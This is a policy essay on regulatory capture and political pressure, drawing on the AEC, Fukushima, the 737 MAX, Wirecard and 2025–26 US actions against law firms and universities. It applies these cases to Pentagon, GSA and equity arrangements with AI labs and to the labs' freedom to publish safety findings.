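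In July 1970 *The Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. Livermore blamed budget cuts and said that seven people had moved by mutual agreement and three because their work no longer deserved support, which accounts for only ten of the 11. Gofman lost two of his 12 staff but did not consider this a reprisal, because other offices had lost as many or more.

Walker concludes that the cut to Tamplin's group was retaliation, although he could not establish whether the commissioners voted for it or officials arranged it informally. His reasons are that Tamplin lost far more than others did, and that Tamplin's superiors lost interest in his work only after he began to criticise nuclear power in public. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Other participants remembered the conflict differently, and the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*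 directs readers to rival accounts by Gofman and Totter.

Punishing a scientist by taking away his staff is easier to deny than firing him. An AI lab's managers could similarly punish a safety team by giving it less computing power. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a change of priorities, and it would not appear in a count of dismissals.

The penalty won Tamplin sympathetic press coverage and hurt the AEC's credibility, and he kept speaking out. The government commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review radiation risks, and Calabrese argues in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that the dispute changed how governments assess cancer risk in the United States and worldwide. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for power stations that were about a hundredth of the old limit on public radiation exposure. Walker thinks the AEC acted partly because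 the targets were achievable and partly because of its critics. The AEC also feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first.

The two men's science fared less well than their cause, because most radiation experts rejected their assumptions. Walker says that they also misdescribed the existing rules and alarmed the public needlessly. They accused their opponents of lying, too. This doesn't excuse the retaliation, but it makes the case harder to judge, because managers who punish a critic can often point to a real mistake or a rude letter.

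In 1974 Congress voted to break up the AEC. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over weapons and energy research. The AEC had lost credibility partly because of the Livermore dispute, but also because it had resisted responsibility for the hot water that power stations discharged into rivers and had read a new environmental law as narrowly as it could.

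### Fukushima

In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was still part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March, an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 it reported that TEPCO and the safety agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the plant's power. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the agency did not require it to. The inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

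TEPCO and its regulators each had a reason to avoid addressing the danger, so no minister needed to threaten anybody. New safety rules would have interfered with TEPCO's operations and weakened its position in lawsuits. The regulators had told the public that nuclear plants were safe, and a demanding new rule would have implied that they had been wrong.

Parliament's inquiry was one of four major investigations. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares them and finds they mostly agree that oversight was weak and preparation poor, though TEPCO's own report differs on some points. The investigators worked for different sponsors and had different reasons to shift the blame, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and kept it separate from the officials who promote nuclear power, according to the Investigation Commission on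 the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026).

The company and its regulator both knew about the tsunami risk, and neither told the public plainly until the plant had flooded. By contrast, the Livermore scientists could publish their estimates because university employees had done the work and magazines wanted to print it. When only a company and a friendly regulator know about a danger, it doesn't get published unless an employee leaks it.

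### Boeing's authorised representatives

In American aviation, the regulator may not learn what the company knows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its checking of new aircraft to the manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. They have the technical knowledge the FAA needs, but Boeing pays them.

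Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations. The company added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had reasons to say little about the MCAS software. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, the agency might have examined it more closely and required pilots to train in simulators. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reported. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transport committee, said Boeing staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company.

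Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken about ten in a simulated failure and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA or airlines, and the law did not require it to. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorised representative raised safety concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

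FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so it is not neutral, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

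BaFin went after journalists to shield Wirecard, while the FAA shielded Boeing by letting the company's employees decide much of what the agency would hear. AI labs could also end up deciding much of what the government hears, since they run most of the safety tests on their own models and know about many results that a government tester would have to ask for. A lab employee who also reported to the government would face the same conflict as Boeing's representatives, and would need protection from both the lab and officials.

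### Incompetence, money and complexity

Each of these regulators could have failed without favouring anyone. A lack of resources is the least convincing explanation in Wirecard's case, because ESMA found that the German authorities had enough skilled staff. Confusion over responsibilities explains more. A private panel examined companies' accounts first, and BaFin could step in later, but the two disagreed about which of them should deal with fraud. BaFin's accounting team did not know about some press reports that had sent Wirecard's shares down sharply. Serious allegations about the company's most suspect business appeared early in 2019, but neither body extended its examination to that business until October.

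Money and expertise may matter more in the American cases. In 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 employees and its contractors had about 125,000, so the agency got much of its knowledge from people whose work it was supposed to judge. The FAA would need many more engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. A regulator in this position can depend on an industry without being loyal to it.

An inspector who misses a fault helps the company, whether the inspector is corrupt, overworked or confused. A run of mistakes that all help the company is therefore not proof of bias, even though five in a row would all help it only about 3 per cent of the time if errors were equally likely to help or hurt. What officials do after somebody tells them about the fault is better evidence, because ignorance can no longer explain it.

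| Case | What an innocent explanation could cover | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | Two supervisors each misunderstood the other's role | BaFin's complaint against the journalists after the exchange found no clear wrongdoing |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Nobody could measure the harm from low doses directly | The loss of nearly all of Tamplin's staff |
| Fukushima | Forecasts of rare tsunamis are very uncertain | Five years in which the regulator knew the plant was unprepared and ordered nothing |
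| 737 MAX | The FAA may have had too few experts to check everything | Managers' decisions to overrule the experts it had |

Even the last column does not prove political favour. BaFin may have believed that short sellers were attacking a sound company, and an FAA manager may have thought that Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than the FAA's. A regulator who has trusted a company for years can dismiss a warning in good faith, and from outside this looks the same as favouritism.

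Most of this evidence also exists only because something went badly wrong. The House committee got Boeing's internal records and heard from whistleblowers after 346 people had died, and Japan's parliament questioned TEPCO after the meltdown. Investigators have had less reason to examine regulators who were just as close to an industry but avoided a disaster. Fisman and Wang likewise found reports of safety violations at politically connected Chinese companies only in years with deaths. If a lab and its government testers agreed to overlook a fault that never caused an accident, outsiders would probably not find out.

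## Case histories: US law firms and universities under federal pressure since 2025

Within a few months in 2025, the Trump administration put similar pressure on more than a dozen law firms and several universities, some of which fought while others paid. These institutions are the closest comparison for AI labs, which also value their independence, have a lot to lose and face the same administration.

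### What the orders threatened

On 6 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and defended Joe Biden's 2020 victory in court. By 9 April he had signed similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey.

The orders revoked lawyers' security clearances, barred them from federal buildings and threatened the government contracts of the firms' clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* notes that contractors would also have had to disclose whether they had hired the firms. This pressure on clients was probably the most dangerous part, because even a firm that sells the government nothing can lose a client that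 does, such as an aircraft maker that depends on the Pentagon and can easily find other lawyers. A supply chain risk designation puts the same kind of pressure on an AI lab's customers.

The government says it was dealing with racial discrimination in the firms' diversity programmes and with risks to national security. Presidents have wide power over security clearances. But in the order against Perkins Coie, the president also attacked the firm's work for its clients, which is hard to explain as a security measure.

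### The firms that sued

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March, and Judge Beryl Howell blocked parts of the order the next day and struck it down on 2 May. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she held that the order violated the firm's right to petition the government and its clients' right to counsel, and that its ban on certain diversity policies was too vague. Howell (2025) observed in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no earlier president had issued such an order against a prominent law firm.

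Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey also sued and won. All four judges found that the orders violated the First Amendment, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. Judge John Bates wrote that the order before him "seeks to chill legal representation the administration doesn't like" (The Washington Times, 2026).

These victories protected only the firms that won them, as Howell confirmed when the government asked her to clarify her ruling. A firm that expected to be next therefore had to wait for an executive order against it and then sue, while its clients considered whether to leave. The American Bar Association has brought a broader challenge, but in August 2026 the Justice Department was still trying to disqualify the association's lawyers, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*.

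The government appealed all four rulings. On 2 March 2026 it told the appeals court that it was dropping the appeals, but it reversed that decision within a day. The court heard the case on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* cited a lawyer who thought the government's best chances were a dissent by one judge or a revival of the orders' provisions on security clearances. The Clearinghouse still lists the Perkins Coie case as ongoing, with a docket updated to late July 2026. A split result could leave a firm free to enter federal buildings and keep its clients, but unable to read the classified documents in a national security case.

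Perkins Coie survived the order and completed a merger with the firm Ashurst in June 2026 (Ashurst Perkins Coie, 2026). The merger does not show how many clients the firm lost because of the order.

### The firms that settled

Paul Weiss settled within a week of the order against it. The firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the White House supported, and Trump withdrew the order. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that the order could have destroyed the firm and that competitors were trying to take its clients and lawyers. If an AI lab's rivals also gain customers when officials punish it, the free-rider problem among labs could be worse than the earlier example suggests.

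Eight more firms made deals before Trump had signed any order against them:

| Firms | Free work promised by each |
|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | $100 million |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million |

The nine deals total $940 million. The Paul Weiss deal meets all three tests of patronage, since the president chose the firm, penalized it but not similar firms, and lifted the penalty in return for support. In the other eight deals, the government used the threat of punishment to get promises of $900 million from firms it had not yet punished, and it had to punish only a few firms to do so.

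The ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026) reports that Kirkland did about $11.8 million of free work for federal agencies, including $4 million for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Defense Department. Marc Elias, a lawyer and fierce critic of the deals, cites news reports in *Big Law sold out to save itself* that Kirkland estimated it had done another $18.7 million of work for outside clients. If both sums count, Kirkland had delivered about a quarter of its pledge after 19 months. The agency work took about 6,400 hours, which values it at about $1,800 an hour, much more than a lawyer's hour costs the firm.

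Officials also asked Kirkland to work on renaming the Kennedy Center, a Washington concert hall and theatre, and on challenges to the Postal Service's handling of mail ballots, but the firm refused. The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026) reports that Kirkland says it kept its discretion, while three Democratic lawmakers call the deal coerced. Both could be right, because a firm can sign under threat and still keep the right to choose its cases.

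These requests fit Shleifer and Vishny's doubts about whether such deals hold. But Kirkland could also deliver slowly and refuse requests, which their theory emphasizes less. An AI lab that made a vague promise of support would have similar freedom, but much less if it had signed an any-lawful-use term.

### Who still sues the government

Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* notes that most large firms neither sued nor settled. If those firms stopped taking cases against the government, that would be the best available evidence that punishing a few organisations silences the rest. This effect is easier to study in litigation than in safety research because courts keep public records of who represents whom.

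Reuters' *How Trump's crackdown on law firms is undermining legal defenses* is based on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, contact with more than 70 non-profit groups and an analysis of court dockets. Reuters examined 865 lawsuits filed after Trump returned to office that used the Administrative Procedure Act, the law for challenging federal agencies' decisions. The country's 50 top firms represented the plaintiffs in only 3 per cent of them, or about 26 cases. By then the administration had acted against or made deals with 14 firms, so at least 36 of the top 50 were in neither group, and those 36 averaged less than one case each.

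beSpacific's *Nation’s biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* reproduces a count of the law firms suing the government up to mid-September of the first year of each Trump term. Firms with fewer than 500 lawyers made up 60 per cent of the total in the first term and nearly 90 per cent in the second, so the share of larger firms fell from about 40 per cent to little more than 10 per cent.

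The same article says that large firms also brought fewer cases, so the growth in lawsuits cannot explain the whole drop in their share. Growth alone could lower the share even if no large firm withdrew. For example, if 40 of 100 firms suing in the first term had been large, and 40 of 400 in the second, the share would have fallen from 40 to 10 per cent.

Neither count shows why the firms withdrew. Their corporate clients may prefer this administration's policies to those of the first term, or the lawsuits may concern subjects that large firms seldom handle. Small firms are also a poor comparison group, because they take on some of the clients that large firms turn away. The same difficulty arises when AI labs watch one another.

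Interviews give some evidence of the firms' motive. A lawyer who runs free legal work at a major firm that had received no order told Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'* that Trump's actions had "a chilling effect" on which cases firms would take. Fourteen civil rights groups told Reuters that firms they relied on were hesitating, refusing or keeping their help secret. Secret help doesn't appear on a docket, so the counts probably exaggerate how much help has disappeared, though they may still accurately measure how many firms will oppose the government openly. The 14 groups are at most a fifth of those Reuters contacted, and some of the rest may have had no trouble or may not have replied.

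Some law firms became cautious before Trump had punished any of them. Early in February 2025, FBI agents who had investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol looked for lawyers because they feared that officials would publish their names or fire them. Winston & Strawn, which had done free legal work opposing the first Trump administration, declined to represent them, ProPublica reported. beSpacific's *Trump’s War on Big Law Means It’s Harder to Challenge the Administration*, a copy of the same investigation, says the firm turned down several such cases in quick succession. Trump signed his first order against a law firm a month later. A study that compared firms' behaviour before and after that order would count such refusals as normal and underestimate the effect of fear.

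The four court victories do not seem to have reversed the change. In November 2026, Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* described groups that were turning to small firms, solo practitioners and their own staff because some large firms still avoided cases against the government. One reason may be that a firm can lose clients during a case even if it wins. Together, the counts and interviews make it very likely that there was a chilling effect on firms that were never named, though its size remains uncertain.

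### Harvard and Columbia

The administration accused several universities of tolerating antisemitism during protests over the war in Gaza, and used their research funding as leverage to demand changes. Columbia and Harvard responded differently, but they also started from different positions.

| | Columbia | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Research money at stake at first | About $400 million, cancelled in March 2025 | About $2.2 billion, frozen in April 2025 |
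| Endowment in mid-2024 | $14.8 billion | $53.2 billion |
| Response | Accepted many demands in March and settled in July | Refused in April and sued a week later |

Under its settlement of 23 July 2025, Columbia agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years and another $21 million to resolve claims of discrimination against Jewish employees. It admitted no wrongdoing. The government restored most of the cancelled grants and let Columbia compete for new ones. An independent monitor checks that the university keeps its promises, which include reviewing its teaching on the Middle East and disclosing admissions data.

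Columbia's agreement states that it gives the government no authority over hiring, admissions decisions or the content of academic speech. On paper, Columbia kept the control rights that matter most to a university. But a professor who knows that officials once cancelled $400 million of grants may expect them to do it again, regardless of the agreement's terms.

Officials had asked Harvard to change how it disciplined protesters, to allow outside audits of the range of opinion in its departments, and to change its hiring and admissions. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused on 14 April 2025, and the government announced the funding freeze within hours. In September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She also found that officials had skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before the government cuts off funds over discrimination.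 Harvard began to receive some of the money again that month.

Officials also responded to Harvard's refusal in other ways. In May they tried to stop it from enrolling foreign students, but Burroughs blocked the attempt. In late September the health department began a process that could bar the university from all federal grants and contracts. Around the same time, Trump said a $500 million settlement was close, but none was reached that year. The government appealed against the funding ruling in December 2025, and in February 2026 Trump demanded $1 billion. An AI lab that won a lawsuit over a contract could likewise face a dispute over an export licence.

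### Who could afford to fight

Harvard and all four law firms that sued won their first rulings, but this doesn't show that suing would work for other institutions. Those that sued probably chose to partly because they expected to win and could afford to wait. Harvard has more than three times Columbia's endowment, and it put $250 million of its own money into research while its grants were frozen. Susman Godfrey does little except litigation, so suing a president may attract clients. Kirkland, by contrast, earns much of its money from corporate deals, which often need a regulator's approval.

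Firms that fought may have had less to lose in court than firms that settled, so their results do not show that the others should have fought too. Suppose a well-protected firm would lose 10 by fighting in court, a vulnerable one would lose 60, and either would lose 30 by settling. The first fights and the second settles, so an observer sees a loss of 10 from fighting and 30 from settling. If the vulnerable firm were advised to fight because of that evidence, its losses would double. The reported results do show that an organisation can defy this administration and survive for at least a year and a half, which the firms that settled in the spring of 2025 could not have known.

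Unlike law firms and universities, AI labs sell a product that the military wants to use in its operations. That gives a lab some bargaining power, but it also gives officials a reason to force the lab to comply when they might ignore a troublesome university. Selling to the government also complicates a lab's legal position, because a government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to punish critics. Judge Howell's ruling relied partly on clients' right to a lawyer, but customers have no constitutional right to an AI model.

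Small firms could also take on some of the cases that large ones refused, since plenty of lawyers can read a statute and file a complaint, even if they cannot handle as many cases. But if the leading AI labs stopped publishing what they learned from their unreleased models, smaller labs could not publish it instead, because they would not have the models.

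## Documents: what AI labs and governments have agreed

The law firms promised free work to an administration that had threatened them. AI labs have mostly signed more conventional documents, and none of the terms made public so far promises political support or silence. Such a promise would be unlikely to appear in a contract, so the documents are more useful for showing which decisions a lab has handed over and which benefits officials can still withhold.

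### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025, the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced no scores or selection criteria, so the awards look discretionary. But they were not very selective, because four direct competitors got the same $200 million ceiling.

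There was also no sign of a political condition. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had publicly fallen out with President Trump a few weeks earlier, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The award to xAI therefore counts modestly against the idea that the Pentagon was rewarding loyalty that summer. But Musk had also spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump win, so his case could support either view.

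On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

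Hegseth's rule covers every supplier and concerns what the military may do with a product, not what a company says in public, so it does not meet the tests of selectivity and political support. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, though, it removes a control right from every lab. The department also has some say over what the rule permits, because it writes and can revise its own directives on matters such as autonomous weapons.

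OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic over the same term. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI describes three main limits:

- Weapons: the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control".
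- Surveillance: under wording added on 2 March, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement.
- Deployment: the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other checks around a model, and its own security-cleared staff help to oversee the work.

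The limit on weapons adds little, because it forbids only what some law or policy already forbids. OpenAI argued in response that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen it. Two days after OpenAI published its terms, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined whether a contract can do that. The published wording gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which could equally mean the law at the time somebody uses the system.

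The limit on deployment probably protects OpenAI's independence most, because it lets the company block a request without first going to court. OpenAI claimed that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contracts.

Google signed its own contract for classified work in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the contract allows "all lawful use". Most other details come from The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that The Information's account of the permitted uses relied on a single anonymous source and that Google had not confirmed the terms.

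eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* relays a report that Google and the Pentagon agreed the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google got no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it has to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

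Suppose a military analyst asks a model to identify Americans who attended a protest, using location data the department bought from an app company. OpenAI's added wording appears to forbid this, and OpenAI could set its filters to block the request. Under the terms reported for Google, the analyst should not make the request, but if the department's lawyers thought the search lawful, Google could not veto it and might have to loosen a filter that blocked it. Both companies accepted an any-lawful-use term, but OpenAI seems to have kept more of its ability to refuse.

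In May the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". The department said it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. This is sensible purchasing, but it also weakens each lab's bargaining position. A ninth supplier, for example, would struggle to get a veto that eight competitors had done without. Fortune noted that Google could already defend its contract by pointing to similar terms its rivals had accepted.

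There is a good case that all of this is ordinary purchasing. An army that buys trucks does not let the manufacturer decide where to drive them, and voters can remove a government but not a lab's directors. Unlike a truck manufacturer, a lab may keep running its model after the sale and may be the first to notice misuse. That is a reason to leave the lab some control, but it does not make the customer's demand political.

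The demand would look more like patronage if officials relaxed the term for a friendly lab and enforced it strictly against a critic. That makes the difference between OpenAI's and Google's terms worth examining, although the two labs may have asked for different things. Such comparisons could become harder to make if contractors grow more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the appeals court's decision on Anthropic's blacklisting could have that effect.

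### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI*, an executive order on the large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order also tells officials to leave vendors some latitude and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate.

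In December 2025, the budget director's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies their instructions. Hickok (2026) criticised Vought for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. These are faults if the aim is to remove bias from models, but they may help protect a lab's independence, since an official who relies on the vendor's own tests has less opportunity to fail a lab he dislikes.

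The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with templates for its own contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official in charge told buyers that compliance was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording.

On paper, the order is a published rule for all vendors, so it is neither discretionary nor selective. But it is vague enough that officials could apply it in a way that is both. If two models gave the same answer about the effects of an immigration policy, an official could call one answer factual and the other ideological. The order covers what models tell users, not what lab executives say, but a model can also embarrass a government by accurately describing its failures. If agencies treated such answers as bias, they would be demanding that labs suppress them. Showing that this had happened would require records of which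 models agencies rejected and why.

### Terms for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates many purchases for civilian agencies. The first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that a system "must not refuse" a request because of its maker's "discretionary policies". A lab's usage restrictions would have had almost no effect, though the lab would not have had to retrain its model.

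By June the GSA had pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency received more than 75 comments over the summer, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. The comparison below draws on the first draft, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

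| Subject | First draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | The system must be neutral and nonpartisan, and the contractor must not intentionally build in partisan judgments | The contractor must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Officials may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor deals with performance problems | At any time |
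| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs if it broke the neutrality rules | The contractor pays at most 25 per cent of the value of the order |
| Conflict with the contractor's own policies | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

Most of the changes favour the labs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the final version offered "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call some content ideological and then refuse to work with its maker. The power to suspend a model at any time also gives officials more discretion than the first draft did.

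The GSA's retreat, like Fotak and colleagues' results for steel and aluminium tariffs, suggests that public comment can protect suppliers. Hegseth, by contrast, imposed his rule by memo.

The clause may also limit what a lab can publish. The first draft gave the government ownership of the benchmarks and test data it used to assess a model, and let a contractor use government data only for the contract. The final clause defines a category of information that results from the government's use of the model and reveals how the government works. A lab that learned from an agency's records that its model invents details, like the lab in the opening example, might struggle to describe the fault without revealing such information. Officials have good reasons to protect this information, and the wording does not single out embarrassing findings.

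In August and September 2025 the GSA also announced that agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1 an agency, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, for between a year and 18 months. These deals look commercially motivated, because software companies often give products away to win customers and four rivals made similar offers.

Politics could matter more when the cheap periods end. By then an agency may have built much of its work around one model, and it will have to agree on a real price with the lab. Brogaard and colleagues found that politically connected contractors benefited at this stage, after winning the work with a low bid. The final clause would cap removal costs at 25 cents on a $1 order, so a lab with a token-price deal has far more to fear from suspension or a lost renewal.

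These discounts are part of OneGov, a programme in which the GSA negotiates directly with software makers. The GSA made its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Small AI companies may therefore have found it harder to get direct contracts, whatever their politics.

### Government shares in companies

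*Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, by Patterson and Mallaby, reports that Jonathan Hillman's team at the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced federal investments in companies, worth $26.7 billion, by summer 2026. It attributes 17 to the Commerce Department, seven to the Defense Department, six to the International Development Finance Corporation and two to the Energy Department. These add up to 32, so agencies presumably shared some of the deals.

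No single law covers these investments. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government acquired about 92 per cent of the insurer AIG and 60 per cent of General Motors, but Congress had approved the rescues and officials sold the shares within about five years. Officials have more discretion over the recent stakes, which are selective by nature. It is unclear whether the stakes depend on political support.

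The government's influence depends on the kind of holding as well as its size:

- Voting shares let the government help choose directors and approve mergers. A seat on the board also gives it a direct part in decisions and access to confidential information.
- A passive holding earns money if the company does well but gives little or no formal say, because the shares carry no votes or because the government has agreed how to use them.
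- A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. With a warrant at $20 and a share price of $80, the government could make $60 a share. It has no votes until it buys.

The US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, with about 10 per cent. It paid mostly with grants that Intel was already due to receive under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Intel announced that the government would take no board seat and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The government also got a warrant for another 5 per cent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The government can therefore make giving up that majority expensive for Intel without casting a vote.

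Passive government ownership can also change how the rest of the government behaves. Mallaby cited a *New York Times* report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. His department also issues export licences, so a company that depends on them might find such a request hard to ignore. Intel's share price had risen by almost 400 per cent since the government bought its stake.

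The Intel case shows why even a small non-voting stake could matter more than Shleifer and Vishny's basic model implies. If the government held 5 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion, its shares would be worth $50 billion, and a safety finding that reduced the lab's value by 2 per cent would cost the government $1 billion. Government testers would be examining a company whose failures lost their employer money, a financial interest that BaFin did not have when it protected Wirecard.

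Sam Altman presented OpenAI's offer of a 5 per cent stake as a way to let Americans share in the gains from AI. Mallaby thought OpenAI was short of money and suspected it wanted to show investors, before selling shares to the public, that the government would help it win business. Patterson disagreed that the company was struggling. If Mallaby is right, OpenAI would be offering shares in the hope of public contracts. That would be closer to payment for a favour than to patronage, though a gift that a president can advertise to voters may be both.

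Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get voting rights and board seats. Because a law would impose the tax on every large lab, it would be neither discretionary nor selective, so it would not be patronage. Yet it would give officials far more control over what labs publish and refuse than OpenAI's offer would, and an administration could misuse its votes without having to bargain with anyone.

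Both proposals rest on a serious argument about fairness. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the bottom half own about 2.5 per cent. If AI increases the income of people who own companies and reduces the value of labour, public shareholdings could spread the gains. Sanders made a simpler argument about the CHIPS Act in 2022, when he objected to giving profitable companies public money without getting shares in return. That argument is stronger for Intel, which received grants, than for a lab that has mainly sold the government software. Taxpayers also gain only on paper until the government sells its shares or collects dividends.

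As of summer 2026, OpenAI had only offered a stake and Sanders had only proposed his tax. A bill in the House of Representatives would have created a legal framework for the existing investments, and a lawsuit against Intel argued that only Congress can authorise the government to own part of a listed company. If a fund held non-voting shares in every large lab, and ministers could not dismiss its managers, the public would keep much of the return and the government would lose most of its political leverage.

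### Political money

Filings with the Federal Election Commission show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Altman had earlier given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. These are personal gifts, but officials are likely to associate them with OpenAI.

Larger sums have gone to groups that try to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, which Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz support, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It backs candidates who want a single, light set of national rules in place of state AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Public First Action is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, so filings alone would give an incomplete picture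 of this spending.

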